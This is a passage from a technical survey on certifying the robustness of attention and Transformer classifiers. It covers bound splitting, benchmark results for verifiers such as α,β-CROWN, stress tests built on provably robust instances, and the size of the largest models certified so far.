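Attention has no such natural dividing points. The exponential and the product of two uncertain numbers are curved on every range, so splitting shrinks the error without removing it. In an earlier example, a head's output was w(t) · (1 − t), with w(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and t in [−0.5, 0.5]. Multiplying the lowest weight by the lowest value gave a bound of 0.189, while the true minimum is 0.311. The table shows the bound the verifier gets if it divides the range of t into equal pieces and takes the lowest of their bounds.

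| Pieces | Lower bound | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.296 | 0.015 |

Separate ranges for the weight and the value don't capture that the weight is high wherever the value is low. This matters less within a short piece, because neither can vary much there. Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe this as gaining correlations through splitting, which their exact softmax bound cannot do. To prove that the output stays above 0.28, the verifier has to split twice, at t = 0 and t = 0.25. Proving a bound closer to the true minimum takes more splits.

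This example has one input coordinate, while a single perturbed word in the models of Shi and colleagues has 256 coordinates. Halving the range of each one once would produce 2²⁵⁶ boxes, so a practical verifier must choose carefully where to split.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the branch-and-bound mode of α,β-CROWN on selected small attention blocks, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. It averaged 268 to 395 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. Their own method took less than a tenth of a second. They conclude that exact methods, including nonlinear branch and bound, do not scale to dense softmax attention.

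### Weak verifiers and weak models

An attack can sometimes show that a certificate failed because the model is fragile, not because the bound is loose. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports, for each image classifier, the share of inputs that a verifier certifies and the share on which a strong attack fails. If the verifier is sound, the true share of robust inputs is at least the first and at most the second.

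Better attacks narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that runs a classifier on a real input, records the conditions that determined the computation's path, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that violates one of them. The tool could change one input coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image and had 15 minutes per attempt. It changed the predicted label in 60% of 500 pairs of model and image, compared with 15% for a black-box attack. The tests covered three small Transformers and two convolutional networks.

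The tool approximates the softmax, but it checks every suspected label change on the original model, so the changes it reports are real. The other 40% of the pairs remain undecided. Hong and colleagues stress that their tool is not a verifier, because failing to find a label change does not prove that none exists.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed networks and inputs whose robustness they proved mathematically, without using a verifier. If a verifier can't certify one of these instances, the failure must be due to the verifier, not a lack of robustness.

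Two of the constructions use attention. For the softmax version, the proof bounds how far the attention output can move and how quickly the class scores can change in response. If the output can move by at most 0.5 and each score changes by at most 2 per unit of movement, each score can shift by at most 1. The margin between two scores can then fall by at most 2, because one may drop while the other rises, so an original margin of 3 is safe.

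The other version uses linear attention, which replaces the exponentials with a simpler non-negative function. The construction ensures that one key receives at least ρ times the combined weight of the others, and so at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the attention. With ρ = 9, that is 90%. The output then stays close to that key's value vector.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances with a limit of ten minutes each. The table shows how many instances each verifier certified in four of the nine groups. A dash means the verifier could not process the network.

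| Construction (instances) | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention (17) | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention (18) | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Paired ReLUs (14) | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Nearly at the exact radius (31) | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |

Every verifier that could process an attention network certified all of that network's instances, though the times varied widely. For softmax attention, PyRAT took 6 seconds on average, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took about 140.

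The paired ReLUs combine functions such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1), at least one of which is always positive. For x in [−1, 1], either can be zero on its own, so a verifier that bounds them separately can't rule out that both are zero at once. Marabou certified only two of these 14 instances.

The perfect scores on attention don't show that verifiers can handle trained Transformers. The proofs behind those instances use coarse bounds on how much the output can change, so the networks probably have much more margin than they need. Troxell and colleagues also leave residual networks to future work, so none of the instances contains a complete Transformer layer.

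They also propose measurements that help explain why an instance is hard. These include the smallest margin found by sampling, the precision that interval bounds lose and the share of ReLUs whose range crosses zero. Another measures how many input coordinates the margin effectively depends on. For a gradient of (3, 4), it is

(3 + 4)² / (3² + 4²) = 1.96,

so both coordinates matter. If the margin depends on only a few coordinates, splitting them may solve the problem quickly.

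This number is also the square of the ratio between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of a linear bound. For the one-layer Yelp model above, (0.483/0.043)² is about 126. The two radii come from separate runs with different relaxations, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the margin depends on about half of the word's 256 coordinates. Splitting a few of them would therefore not help much.

The known answers also exposed errors in the tools. Several verifiers reported counterexamples for robust instances, often when the perturbation was 0.999 times the exact radius, mainly because of numerical tolerances. In a separate test, a popular verifier certified some instances that were provably not robust, because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug. False certificates are more dangerous than false counterexamples because users would trust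 them. The annual verification competition would not necessarily catch them, because it generally treats an instance as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample.

### The largest models certified so far

If a verifier's bounds become exact as the perturbation shrinks, then, rounding errors aside, it can certify a network of any size at a small enough radius. The size of a certified model therefore means little unless the radius is also given.

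The deepest text classifiers with published certificates appear to be the 12-layer models with a hidden size of 128 used to test GaLileo and DeepT. For these models, the average ℓ2 radius on SST for one perturbed word was below 0.005. In the three-layer SST models of Shi and colleagues, the nearest word that changed the label was 0.59 away on average. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models have different embeddings, but a radius below 0.005 is unlikely to cover many replacement words.

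The six-layer models with a hidden size of 512 that Liu and colleagues certified have about 9.4 million weights in their layers, not counting the embeddings, compared with about 4.6 million in the four layers of TinyBERT and about 85 million each in the standard version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. The radii for much smaller networks suggest that BERT is still too hard to certify tightly, as it was for Shi and colleagues in 2020. The five-layer vision Transformer that Shao and colleagues certified has only about 700,000 parameters, but its certificates cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

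Results on GPT-2 do not yet extend this range to whole classifiers. Ataei's conic certificates cover single heads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies properties of attention in later layers, but this was difficult in tests on a synthetic four-layer Transformer. When the verifier passed zonotopes through successive layers at a perturbation size of 0.005, it certified 12.5% of the cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. At 0.01, it certified none in either layer.

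The paper's single linear approximation of all the earlier layers, described in the section on residual connections, restored the certificates in every setting. But the paper estimates the error of that approximation from 30 perturbed inputs. The largest error among those inputs can be smaller than the largest error in the whole perturbation set, so these certificates are not proofs.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to large language models used as text classifiers. Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee without analysing the network's internals. *CluCERT* measures the certified radius as a number of changed words instead of a distance between embeddings.
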